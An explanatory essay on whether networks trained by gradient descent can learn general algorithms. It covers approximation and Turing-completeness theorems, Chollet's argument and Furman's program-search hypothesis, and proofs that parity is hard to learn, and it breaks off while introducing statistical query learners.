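# Can Gradient Descent Find General Algorithms?

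## What a network can compute and what training can find

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Nearly every network in use today, from image classifiers to the language models behind chatbots, was trained by gradient descent, which sets the parameters by repeatedly changing them a little in whatever direction lowers the error on a set of examples. Since the late 1980s, mathematicians have proved that networks can represent almost any function, and that some kinds of network can carry out any computation. These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. Researchers disagree most sharply about whether it can find general algorithms, which give correct answers on every input of a task, including inputs that are longer than those in training or different in some other way. For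 example, the schoolbook method of long addition works for numbers of any length, unlike a memorised list of sums.

### The model and the training step

A parametric model is a formula with blanks in it, and each way of filling the blanks with numbers gives a definite function. The set of all these functions is the model's hypothesis class. For the formula f(x) = ax + b, with a and b as blanks, the hypothesis class is the set of straight lines, so training can never produce a parabola.

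A neural network has more blanks. The simplest useful design has one hidden layer, and Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, write it in essentially this form:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is a list of n input numbers. Each of the N hidden units multiplies each input by a weight from w, sums the products, adds a constant b, and applies a fixed function σ, called the activation function. A common choice of σ returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's output by a coefficient a and adds up the results. It has (n + 2)N parameters in total. Deep networks feed the outputs of one layer of units into the next.

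Training needs examples, each a pair of an input and its correct output, and a loss, which is a single number for how wrong the current parameters are. A common loss is the squared difference between the model's output and the correct one, averaged over the examples. Write θ for the whole list of parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. One step of gradient descent is then

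θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Take the model f(x) = ax, a single example with input 2 and correct output 6, and a starting value a = 1. The model outputs 2, so the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16, and its slope with respect to a is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. With η = 0.05 the step moves a to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. Further steps bring a towards 3. Large models repeat the same step over billions of parameters, usually with a small sample of the data each time, which makes the descent "stochastic".

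Gradient descent cannot leave the hypothesis class, because it only changes the values of the network's parameters. It also uses only local information, so the slope at the current values doesn't reveal whether much better values lie some distance away.

### Universal approximation

With enough hidden units, a network's hypothesis class is very large. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved this for one hidden layer and any continuous S-shaped σ. For any continuous function g on the unit cube, where every input lies between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a number N of hidden units and a setting of the parameters for which the network's output differs from g(x) by less than ε at every point of the cube. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any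 Function*, showed that σ doesn't have to be S-shaped. Apart from mild regularity conditions, it only has to be something other than a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding units can't raise the degree of the output above that of σ. If σ has degree 3, for example, any sum of such units is a polynomial of degree at most 3.

The theorem's continuity requirement is the smallest obstacle to applying it to algorithms. Bit strings of a fixed length are isolated points, and some continuous function always passes through them. The bounded domain is a more serious limit, because a network that matches g to within a millionth inside the cube may do anything outside it. The theorem also fixes the number of inputs, so it does not cover functions defined on strings of every length.

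For functions with m continuous orders of derivatives, all suitably bounded, Poggio and colleagues put the number of hidden units N needed for accuracy ε on the order of ε^(−n/m), which is the best possible for that class. The case m = 1 shows where the exponent comes from. If only the slope is bounded, the function can rise or fall by about ε more or less independently in each cell of width ε, and the cube contains (1/ε)ⁿ such cells. At ε = 0.1 that is a thousand cells for 3 inputs and 10²⁰ for 20 inputs, constants aside. Mathematicians call this exponential growth in n the curse of dimensionality. The lower bound applies to methods whose parameters vary continuously with the target function, a condition stated in *Tractability of approximation by general shallow networks* (2023).

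Structure in the target function can avoid the curse of dimensionality. Suppose a function of n = 8 variables combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. Poggio and colleagues show that a deep network whose wiring contains the same tree needs on the order of (n − 1)ε^(−2/m) units. With m = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 700, compared with 10⁸ from the bound for functions in general. Algorithms often apply small operations to the results of other small operations, so the exponential bound doesn't rule out computing them with a network of practical size.

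### Turing completeness

The Turing machine is the standard of comparison for inputs of unlimited length. It is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules while reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. A class of models is Turing complete if it can carry out every computation that Turing machines can.

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks, which take their own previous state as input at each step, can simulate any Turing machine. Their units clip values to the range from 0 to 1, and their weights are rational numbers. The network needs 4T steps, plus time proportional to the input's length, to simulate T steps of a Turing machine. A network of 1,058 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

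The network stores the machine's tape in its activations. Splitting the tape at the machine's current position gives two stacks, and the machine operates only on the top of each. The network stores each stack as a base-4 fraction, writing the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 beneath is 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. The network reads the top symbol by computing 4 × 0.8125 − 2 = 1.25, which clips to 1. It removes that symbol by computing 4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25, the code for a stack holding a single 0. A unit can perform all these operations. But each stored symbol takes two bits, so a tape of a thousand symbols needs numbers two thousand bits long, and an ordinary 32-bit number has room for only about a dozen symbols.

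Transformers, the architecture of current language models, produce their output one position at a time and compute each position by attention, a weighted average over other positions. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that transformers are also Turing complete. In their construction, each output records the simulated machine's state and current symbol at one step. No output holds the whole tape, so the network uses attention to look up the machine's last visit to a cell and find the symbol it wrote there. One encoder layer and three decoder layers suffice.

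The proof assumes fractions of unlimited precision, "hard" attention that puts all its weight on the best match, and as many output steps as the computation takes. The result fails at fixed precision because there are then only finitely many distinct labels for positions, so the network loses track of order in long inputs. Pérez and colleagues also remark that completeness "does not ensure the ability to actually learn algorithms in practice". *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) later proved that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function if the prompt contains the right program. This theorem comes with a similar caveat, that the existence of such a transformer does not mean that training produces it.

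Theorists still dispute what the transformer results cover. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, found that most of the proofs let either the precision or the context window, the stretch of text a model can attend to at once, grow with the input. Such a proof describes a family of models, with a bigger member for each longer input. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, came closer to a single model by holding precision and parameter count constant and letting the window grow only with the memory that the computation uses. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that a single transformer of finite precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length. The two theorems are compatible because they assume different transformers. Li and Wang use hard attention and recalculate the position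 labels by a formula whenever the window lengthens, while Qiao and colleagues use ordinary, spread-out attention and fixed labels. Qiao and colleagues also show that, even with unlimited precision, the effect of changing one early symbol on the output shrinks towards zero as the input grows. The same sort of transformer is Turing complete when it has an external memory and simple tools.

### What the examples leave open

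Suppose the hypothesis class does contain the right function. The training examples still have to lead to it, and on their own they cannot. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl. A learner has tasted six, all of them bad, and must predict the other two. Say it predicts "bad" for the first and "tasty" for the second. Four possibilities remain, and all four fit the evidence perfectly:

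| Truth about the two untasted bowls | Share of predictions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| bad, bad | 1/2 |
| bad, tasty | 0 |
| tasty, bad | 1 |
| tasty, tasty | 1/2 |

The average is 1/2. Any other prediction would reorder the right-hand column without changing the average. This is a small case of the no free lunch theorem, whose general version David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. For yes-or-no labels, if every possible labelling counts equally, every learner has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on inputs outside its training data. A method that picks the hypothesis that does worst on held-out data therefore has the same expected error as one that picks the best.

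People often take this to mean that no learner is better than any other. It means that only under the equal weighting, and the equal weighting amounts to assuming that each unseen label is a coin toss whatever came before. In such a world there is nothing to learn. Wolpert himself made no claim that learners perform equally well in practice; his target was the idea that one could prove otherwise without assumptions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, put numbers on how odd the coin-toss world is. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a million have a program even 21 bits shorter than the string itself. The labels of real data sets, by contrast, compress a great deal, and Goldblum and colleagues infer that one learner with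 a taste for simple functions could do well on many unrelated problems. (How far networks have that taste is a matter for measurement.)

Sterkenburg and Grünwald retain a weaker claim that doesn't require weighting all problems equally. Every learner that draws conclusions from data alone does badly on some problem where another learner does well. Every such learner must therefore have an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one solution over another when both fit the data. One source of bias is a small hypothesis class. Fitting a straight line, for example, rules out curves. Large neural networks get little bias this way because of universal approximation, since a class that contains nearly every function includes all the wrong continuations of the data along with the right one. The rest of their bias has to come from how the architecture turns parameters into functions, where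 training starts, and which way gradient descent goes from there.

### Addition as a table and as a rule

One way to add two numbers of up to three digits is to look up the answer in a table. Each number has 1,000 possible values, so the table needs a million entries. For numbers of up to twenty digits, it would need 10⁴⁰.

The other solution is the carry rule, which works from right to left, one column at a time. It adds the two digits and the carry, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries 1 if the result is 10 or more. In 478 + 356, the first column gives 8 + 6 = 14, so the rule writes 4 and carries 1. The second gives 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1. The third gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 834. The rule has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry, and they work for numbers of any length.

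A learner built to look for a column rule would need little data. A thousand random sums cover at most a thousandth of the table, but more than 99% of the time they include all 200 cases. Without that built-in knowledge, even the full table is not enough to identify the general algorithm. A procedure that keeps only the last three digits of each number and then applies the carry rule agrees with true addition on all million entries, but for 1478 + 2356 it gives 834 instead of 3834. This is a shortcut, a solution that fits the training data but fails on inputs where the general algorithm succeeds. Adding four-digit sums to the training set rules out this shortcut but not one that keeps the last four digits, and because every finite training set has a longest example, some shortcut of this kind will always fit it.

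The limits on Turing completeness hardly matter for addition if the digits arrive in pairs from the right, since the network only has to remember the carry between columns. A small recurrent network can do this at fixed precision. If the numbers are written as text, one after the other, the model has to look further back for the matching digit as the numbers get longer. Cui and colleagues show that a fixed transformer that compresses earlier text into short summaries cannot even check binary sums of every length in this format.

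### Four questions about any algorithm

Whether training will produce a given algorithm therefore depends on four separate things.

1. **Can the class express it?** Some setting of the parameters has to compute the algorithm. A network with six input slots, one per digit, can add three-digit numbers, but a four-digit number does not even fit into it.

2. **Do the data single it out?** Other functions in the class may fit every training example equally well. For addition at unlimited length there are always such rivals.

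3. **Does the learner prefer it?** Where rivals remain, the inductive bias decides between them. A bias towards short descriptions might favour the carry rule over a million-entry table. It is less clear that it would favour the carry rule over the same rule cut off at three digits.

4. **Does the search reach it?** Gradient descent has to arrive at a suitable setting with feasible amounts of data and computing time. It can fail here even when a small network would do the job, and parity functions, which report whether an odd number of the bits in a chosen set are 1, are the standard example.

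## The argument against general learning and the opposing claim

The best-known argument that gradient descent cannot find general algorithms comes from François Chollet, the creator of the neural network library Keras. Chollet first made it in 2017 and has since put more weight on a narrower version. In January 2026, the researcher Zach Furman defended nearly the opposite view, that deep learning works because it is a practical way to search for programs. They disagree more about what training finds than about what networks can compute.

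### Chollet's argument of 2017

Chollet published the argument in *The limitations of deep learning*, a Keras Blog post from May 2017. A network first turns its input into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space of many dimensions. Each layer moves the point by a simple transformation, and the network is a chain of these transformations. Gradient descent needs slopes, so the chain has to be differentiable. Chollet took this to mean that the mapping from input to output must be smooth and continuous. He compared the chain of transformations to uncrumpling a paper ball with many small hand movements.

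The second premise is that a model of this kind needs examples spread densely over the range of inputs it will receive, because it learns its transformation point by point. Chollet wrote that a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn the launch settings that land a rocket on the moon, while people who know some physics need one or a few. He called what networks do "local generalization", meaning that they work only on inputs close to those in the training data.

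The third premise, that most programs cannot be expressed as deep learning models, contains two different claims. Chollet argued that for most tasks, either no network of practical size can do the job, or one exists but training may fail to find it because the required transformation is too complex or the right data don't exist. He concluded that programming, long-term planning and algorithmic handling of data were out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them", and that even learning to sort a list would be tremendously difficult.

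His main example was a data set of hundreds of thousands, or even millions, of product descriptions written by managers, each paired with the engineers' matching source code. Chollet said that nobody could use it to train a deep learning model to turn a description into code. That task is now routine. In April 2026, Mint's *If AI can code, why are Big Tech founders coding again?* described developers who increasingly state the outcome they want and leave the code to a machine. Meta expected 65% of the engineers in its core product groups to generate more than three-quarters of their code with AI by the middle of the year. The code still contains errors, and today's models learn from far more than pairs of descriptions and programs. But they are deep networks trained by gradient descent, and Chollet's conclusion covered any amount of data, so something in his argument is wrong, or at least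 too strong.

The third edition of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), repeats the premises almost word for word. At this point in the argument, however, its chapter *Future of AI* uses the example of adding two numbers written as digits. Chollet writes that a chain of continuous transformations is a very poor fit for step-by-step logic such as place value and carrying.

### Carrying with a continuous function

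Carrying is easy to test. Let s be the sum of two digits and the incoming carry, so that s is a whole number from 0 to 19, and let σ again return its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

carry = σ(s − 9) − σ(s − 10)

gives the right answer every time. For s = 9 it is 0 − 0 = 0, for s = 10 it is 1 − 0 = 1, and for s = 19 it is 10 − 9 = 1. The digit to write down is s − 10 × carry. Two hidden units therefore compute the carry exactly in all 200 cases of the column rule. The function is continuous, since it climbs in a straight line between 9 and 10, and an s of 9.5 would produce half a carry. But no column of digits adds up to 9.5.

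Chollet concedes in the same chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* that a continuous surface can, to an extent, represent a discrete program, just as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of separate points. The carry function shows that this can take few parameters.

Chollet also conflated two kinds of continuity in his 2017 argument. Gradient descent needs the output to change smoothly when the parameters change. Chollet inferred that the output must also change smoothly when the input changes, which doesn't follow. Let step(x) be 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise. The model a × step(x) jumps at x = 0, but its output changes smoothly with a, so gradient descent can fit a. In the model step(x − b), however, a small change in b leaves the output the same on almost every example, so the slope is zero and gives no direction for adjusting b.

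Most parameters in a deep network are like b, because a change in an early layer affects the loss only through the later layers. If the later layers responded in jumps, the loss would have no slope for the early layers to follow. Chollet's inference is therefore about right for the inside of a network, but it fails at the input and output, where a language model uses discrete operations. The model begins by looking up each token (a word or a piece of one) in a table of vectors, and it ends by choosing a token.

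### Where continuity sets a limit

The carry function can ramp between whole numbers because they lie 1 apart. Continuity becomes a restriction when inputs that need different answers get very close together. Attention can cause this because it takes averages. In an evenly weighted average over n symbols, changing one symbol moves the result by about 1/n. As n grows, that change shrinks toward zero, and no fixed continuous function on a closed, bounded range can keep changing its output by the same amount in response.

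In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved a general version for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most language models, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. They assume that the vectors encoding positions stay within a closed, bounded region however long the input gets. Under this assumption, for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that if two inputs have the same length and last token, and differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions, the model's output probabilities for them differ by at most ε. The value of δ depends on the transformer and on ε, but not on the length of the input.

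The sequence 1010010001…, in which each block of 0s is one longer than the last, shows what the theorem excludes. Only 200 of its first 20,100 symbols are 1s, just under 1%, and the share keeps falling. By the theorem's measure, the sequence becomes almost the same as an unbroken row of 0s. A transformer that confidently continues the row of 0s with another 0 must eventually do the same for this sequence, even where a 1 is due. So no single transformer of this kind can learn both sequences, if learning means that beyond some length the correct token always scores higher than every other token by a fixed margin. A single transformer can learn any finite collection of repeating patterns, but none can learn all repeating patterns.

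This is a limit on expressivity, because it holds for every setting of the parameters, and it applies to inputs of unlimited length. The theorem doesn't apply to inputs shorter than 1/δ, since changing even one symbol exceeds the permitted share. Pasten and colleagues also tested language models on a row of 190 zeros, changing some of them to 1s. With one symbol changed, every model still predicted 0 in all 100 trials, and with nine changed, nearly all of them did. This is weak evidence of a defect, since 0 is a sensible guess after such a row. The models became markedly more sensitive when the researchers replaced standard attention with a version that scales with the logarithm of the input's length, which is stronger evidence.

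The theorem describes the probabilities that the model computes before the software chooses a token. If the software always chooses the most likely token, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 produce one token and probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 produce another, a jump that a continuous function can't make. The chosen token goes back into the model as an exact symbol, without the imprecision of the numbers that produced it. A model that writes out an addition column by column therefore only has to give the correct digit the highest probability at each column, and small numerical errors don't build up.

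In a companion post on the Keras Blog from the same month, *The future of deep learning*, Chollet made a partial exception for recurrent networks because they apply their transformation repeatedly in a loop. He still thought them extremely limited, partly because they carry information between steps as points in a continuous space. A language model that writes down its intermediate steps also runs in a loop, but the steps it writes are discrete symbols. This complicates training because gradients do not pass through discrete choices. Developers get around this by training on text in which the right next token is already known, or by using reinforcement learning to reward sequences that turn out well.

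### Programs that fit into a network

Chollet's claim that most programs have no practical network is true in one sense. A yes-or-no function of 30 bits has about a billion possible inputs. A typical function like this has no pattern, so describing it takes about a billion bits, and a network whose parameters take up fewer bits can't compute it. But neither can a program shorter than that. To support his argument, Chollet needs examples of functions that have a short, fast program but no practical network.

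Such examples are hard to find, because networks can implement digital circuits. If x and y are bits, σ(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, which makes it an AND gate, and 1 − x is a NOT gate. These two gates are enough to build any Boolean circuit, a fixed wiring of operations on single bits. A network can implement the circuit with about one unit per gate, plus some units that pass values along to later layers. A Turing machine that runs for T steps on inputs of a given length can be unrolled into a circuit with at most about T² gates, up to a constant factor. So for every program that runs in polynomial time, and for each input length, there is a network of polynomial size that computes the same function.

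Engineers choose a network's hypothesis class in advance, as they would choose straight lines or parabolas, but this class excludes few efficient algorithms as long as the network can grow with the task. A polynomial size can still be enormous, since by this bound a program of a million steps might need a trillion gates. When each step needs the result of the one before, a general construction also needs depth, because it puts the steps in successive layers. A model with a hundred layers can fit only a limited number of these steps before it must write a token and continue from there.

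Expressivity alone is of little use, however. In an online discussion of whether Turing completeness puts human-level AI within reach of current methods, one participant described a learner that generates a random Turing machine, tests it on the data, keeps it if it beats all earlier ones, and repeats. This learner will eventually find any computable rule. But if the rule takes 100 specific bits to write down and each try is 100 random bits, the learner needs about 2¹⁰⁰ tries on average (roughly 10³⁰), which makes the method useless despite its huge hypothesis class. The participant added that a network with one hidden layer is also universal, but engineers use deep networks with more structure because they learn faster.

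### When the network exists and training misses it

Chollet has come to emphasize this side of the argument. In a panel discussion published in March 2025, he said that working with Christian Szegedy at Google on proving theorems with neural networks had convinced him that gradient descent cannot learn discrete algorithms, even when the network can represent the correct solution. The carry function and the circuit construction are not evidence against this claim, because a person worked out their parameters by hand.

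Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) compare the two cases in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Their small logic puzzles list some facts ("Alice is happy") and some rules ("if happy and smart, then kind"), then ask whether a further statement follows. A simple algorithm called forward chaining solves them all. It finds rules whose conditions are already proved, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand a set of parameters that makes BERT, an early transformer language model, carry out this algorithm. The first layer reads the puzzle, and later layers each perform one round of chaining. The hand-set model solved every puzzle of up to ten steps, using only a small part of its parameters.

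They then trained the same architecture by gradient descent on puzzles of up to six steps. They generated 560,000 puzzles by drawing facts and rules at random and working out the answers, and another 560,000 by fixing the answers first and drawing facts and rules to match. Either method can produce any puzzle in the set, and forward chaining solves both kinds equally well. The trained models did not:

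| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Steps needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 6 | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 6 | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 2 | 99.9% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 2 | 53.0% |
| Both kinds | Answers first, slightly altered | 6 | 55.2% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to reliance on statistical clues. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a puzzle with many rules is more likely to have the answer "true". In the rules-first set, counting the rules beats guessing. Balancing the data removes this clue, but there are countless others, many too complicated to find and remove. A model that combines enough of them scores well on familiar puzzles without chaining rules.

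The experiment shows that training can miss a general algorithm even when the network has ample capacity to implement it, but not that this failure is inevitable. Zhang and colleagues used one small model from the early years of the transformer, and the model had to answer without writing down intermediate steps.

Chollet would have predicted this failure from the premise about dense samples, because even 560,000 puzzles are a sparse sample of all those possible. But sparse data are not always a handicap. A thousand random three-digit sums are a dense sample for a learner that adds by columns, but a very sparse one for a learner that compares whole sums. The amount of data training requires therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, not on continuity alone.

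The second half of the 2017 argument's third premise survives, since training may fail to find a suitable network even if one exists. The premise about dense samples holds only for learners that lack the right bias. As claims about what networks can represent, the other parts are either wrong or true only in special settings, such as the inputs of unlimited length in Pasten's theorem. Sceptics of current methods still disagree about what limits them. The news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from July 2026, describes some who think that the structure of language models can never represent the world as people do, and others who suspect that the problem is how developers train them.

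### Deep learning as a search for programs

Furman's case starts from an ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every program that fits the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. On any sequence, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on the predictor's complexity. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and even the approximations take exponential time. Furman hypothesizes that deep learning achieves something similar by a different method, with a practical amount of computation. He presents this as a view many researchers at the leading AI companies already hold.

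Furman defines a program as a solution built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Without that limit, a piece could take in the whole input and be a lookup table. A specialist in program synthesis objected that the hypothesis seemed to say only that programs are fancy curves. Furman replied that he was claiming the reverse. Fitting a polynomial is also a search over functions, but nobody would call it a search for programs. He also says that deep learning's search space includes essentially every efficiently computable function, and that a preference for simplicity guides the search.

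The most direct evidence comes from researchers who have examined the internals of trained networks and found step-by-step methods, for example for modular addition. Furman adds several indirect arguments. Networks of practical size can handle images with a million pixels, although the curse of dimensionality rules that out for functions in general, so he infers that the functions people care about break down into small steps, as programs do. An image classifier that generalises well from correct labels can also memorise labels assigned at random. On Furman's account, a short program can produce the correct labels but not the random ones, so training on random labels has to produce something like a lookup table. He also points out that networks with different architectures often learn similar internal representations.

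This evidence is not conclusive. Functions that break down into small steps would be easier to represent whether or not training favors short programs, and Furman concedes that researchers have seldom managed to dissect a trained network cleanly. Zhang's logic puzzles are also hard for the hypothesis to explain. Forward chaining is a short program that BERT had the capacity to represent, but BERT learned to rely on many statistical clues instead. Defenders could answer that the clues were simpler for the network, but without a measure of simplicity that applies to networks, they could explain away any result this way.

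Chollet accepts more of this picture than his slogans suggest. In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he said language models mostly store reusable bits of programs, because a fixed number of parameters forces them to compress what they learn. Patel brought up networks that memorise their training examples and much later get new ones right. Chollet described this as memorisation plus a pressure towards simpler mappings, and agreed it leads to generalisation. He maintained that the generalisation stays local because the model is still a curve, and said he would change his mind if models could adapt to tasks unlike anything in their training data.

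### Two gaps in the hypothesis

Furman names two problems that his hypothesis leaves unsolved. One is how to define a program when the parameters vary continuously. The definition must involve more than the function the network computes, because a memorised table and a general method may give identical answers on a finite set of inputs, and the hypothesis depends on telling them apart. Dividing the space of parameter settings into regions, one for each program, is also difficult, because a continuous path connects any two settings and the network's behaviour changes gradually along it.

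Suppose a network adds four-digit numbers correctly, except that it multiplies the thousands digit of the answer by a parameter t and then rounds. At t = 0 it drops the thousands digit, and at t = 1 it adds properly. At t = 0.92 it gets thousands digits up to 6 right but turns 7 into 6. Above roughly t = 0.945 it gets every digit right, although it still computes the answer in the same way. There is no obvious value of t at which the missing step became part of the program.

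Furman's best lead is that some parameters don't affect what a network does. A network with a hidden unit that never switches on behaves like a smaller network, so training can in effect add or remove parts by turning such units on or off. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, studies parameter settings like these. Furman hopes that it will eventually define what a program inside a network is, but it has not done so yet.

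The other gap is the search. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, and gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position. It would have to favour short programs, although the loss does not measure length, and reach them in reasonable time. The adding network shows how this can work in a favourable case. If the true thousands digit is d, the squared error before rounding is (1 − t)²d², which falls steadily as t goes from 0 to 1. Half of the missing step gives a lower error than none of it, so the slope leads to the complete rule, provided the training data include sums that reach the thousands.

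Furman suspects that something like this happens widely. The squared error is a bowl-shaped function of the outputs, so if training could adjust the outputs directly, the error would fall along every straight path to the correct ones. Any obstacle must therefore come from how the parameters determine the outputs. He conjectures that simple programs lie along the paths to more complex ones, so that gradient descent can build the complex programs from the simple ones. He calls this speculative, and it cannot hold for every rule. For example, with a parity function on random bits, a version that omits just one relevant bit predicts the answer no better than chance.

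## Proofs that gradient descent fails on some simple rules

A parity function takes a string of n bits and computes whether an odd number of the bits at a chosen set of positions S are 1. The rule is simple, since a program can compute it by reading the bits in S and flipping a single bit of memory at each 1. Yet if S is unknown and large, gradient descent makes almost no progress towards finding it, whatever network it trains. The core of the proof is a few lines of algebra, but applying it to real training runs takes further assumptions, and how much the result matters depends on them.

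### Why the gradient barely depends on the answer

If we write each bit as −1 when it is 1 and +1 when it is 0, the parity function for S, χ_S(x), is the product of the bits in S. This product is −1 when an odd number of them are −1. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) calculated how much the gradient depends on S when every input bit is an independent fair coin toss.

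The proofs start from the fact that any two different parity functions are uncorrelated. In the product of χ_S and χ_T, each bit that belongs to both sets appears twice and cancels, because (−1)² = 1² = 1. If S and T differ, at least one bit belongs to only one of them and remains in the product. The remaining bits are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, so their product averages 0. Two different parity functions therefore agree on exactly half of all inputs, even if their sets differ by a single position.

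Now let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the correct answer, and ½(p(x) − h(x))² the loss on one example. Let g_j(x) be the slope of the output with respect to parameter j. The gradient's entry for that parameter is

(average of p(x)g_j(x)) − (average of h(x)g_j(x))

The last average is the correlation between the target and the slope g_j. It is the only average that involves h, so it contains all the information about S in the gradient.

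A slope can't correlate strongly with many parity functions at once. Because they are mutually uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, they behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of g_j's correlations with all 2ⁿ of them add up to no more than the mean square of g_j. If S is drawn at random, the expected squared correlation is at most that total divided by 2ⁿ. Adding up over all the parameters gives

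mean square of the target-dependent part ≤ G²/2ⁿ

where G² is the mean squared length of the gradient of the network's output.

For n = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no more than 1/32,768 of G. Training also has to estimate the gradient from a sample. With m random examples, the root-mean-square sampling error in this part is about G/√m, which falls to the size of the part itself only when m reaches about 2³⁰. Each step would then need about 1.07 billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs.

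The bound holds for every architecture, since a deeper or wider network only changes the slopes, and each new slope's correlation is still divided among a billion parity functions. Gradient descent can fail even when the network is large enough to represent the function. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n units, although 3n/2 are enough to represent any parity function. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing. The difficulty comes from not knowing S, because a designer who knew it could build the right parity function into the network.

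### Solving the same problem with equations

Another method finds S easily from the same data. Go back to writing bits as 0 and 1, and let s_i be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknowns s_i, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose n = 3 and the data contain these examples:

| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
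| 011 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 111 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the top and bottom equations gives s₃ = 1. The middle one then gives s₂ = 0 and the top one s₁ = 1, so S contains positions 1 and 3. This method is Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations in school. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, note that it needs only slightly more than n examples. For n = 30, forty random examples determine S more than 99.9% of the time, and solving the equations takes a few tens of thousands of single-bit operations.

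Elimination works because it keeps the examples separate and combines them exactly, whereas a gradient averages them. But because elimination is exact, one wrong label can lead to the wrong set. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong at random, learning parity becomes hard for every known method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cites an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman that runs in subexponential time but is still far from practical for large n.

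### From a weak signal to a failed training run

A computer with unlimited precision might amplify even a tiny signal, so a proof that training fails has to assume that something masks the signal.

*Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) assumes that every gradient has an error of up to ε, where ε is the cube root of the bound on the mean square. At any given parameter setting, all but a fraction ε of the possible targets then have gradients within ε of one fixed vector. For those targets, the algorithm may receive exactly the fixed vector, which contains no information about the target. After T steps, the algorithm has received information about at most a fraction Tε of the targets.

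For parity on 150 bits with G = 1, ε is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, which is close to the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. Even after a hundred trillion steps, training could return the same network for over 90% of the targets. But at 30 bits, ε is about 0.001 and the argument rules out success in little more than the first hundred steps, so sampling error better explains the failed experiment. The argument also allows for the worst possible errors, and real rounding errors aren't chosen to hinder training.

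Shamir proved the result for a wider family of targets, periodic functions of a weighted sum of the inputs, with inputs drawn from smooth distributions such as the bell curve. One of his examples is the cosine of a weighted sum of two inputs, learned by a model of the same form. The loss has one peak and two lowest points, both perfect solutions, so descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But the loss is almost flat except near those three points, and with many inputs a random start almost certainly lands in the flat region. Smooth input distributions are therefore not enough to guarantee learning. Shamir also showed, under an assumption from complexity theory, that simple target networks are not enough either, at least for learners unaffected by linear transformations of the inputs.

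### Learners that receive only averages

Parity was a standard hard case long before deep learning. In the 1990s the computer scientist Michael Kearns defined the statistical query learner, which learns from averages over the data instead of individual examples. It submits a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, along with a tolerance τ, and gets back the average of q over the data with an error of up to τ.

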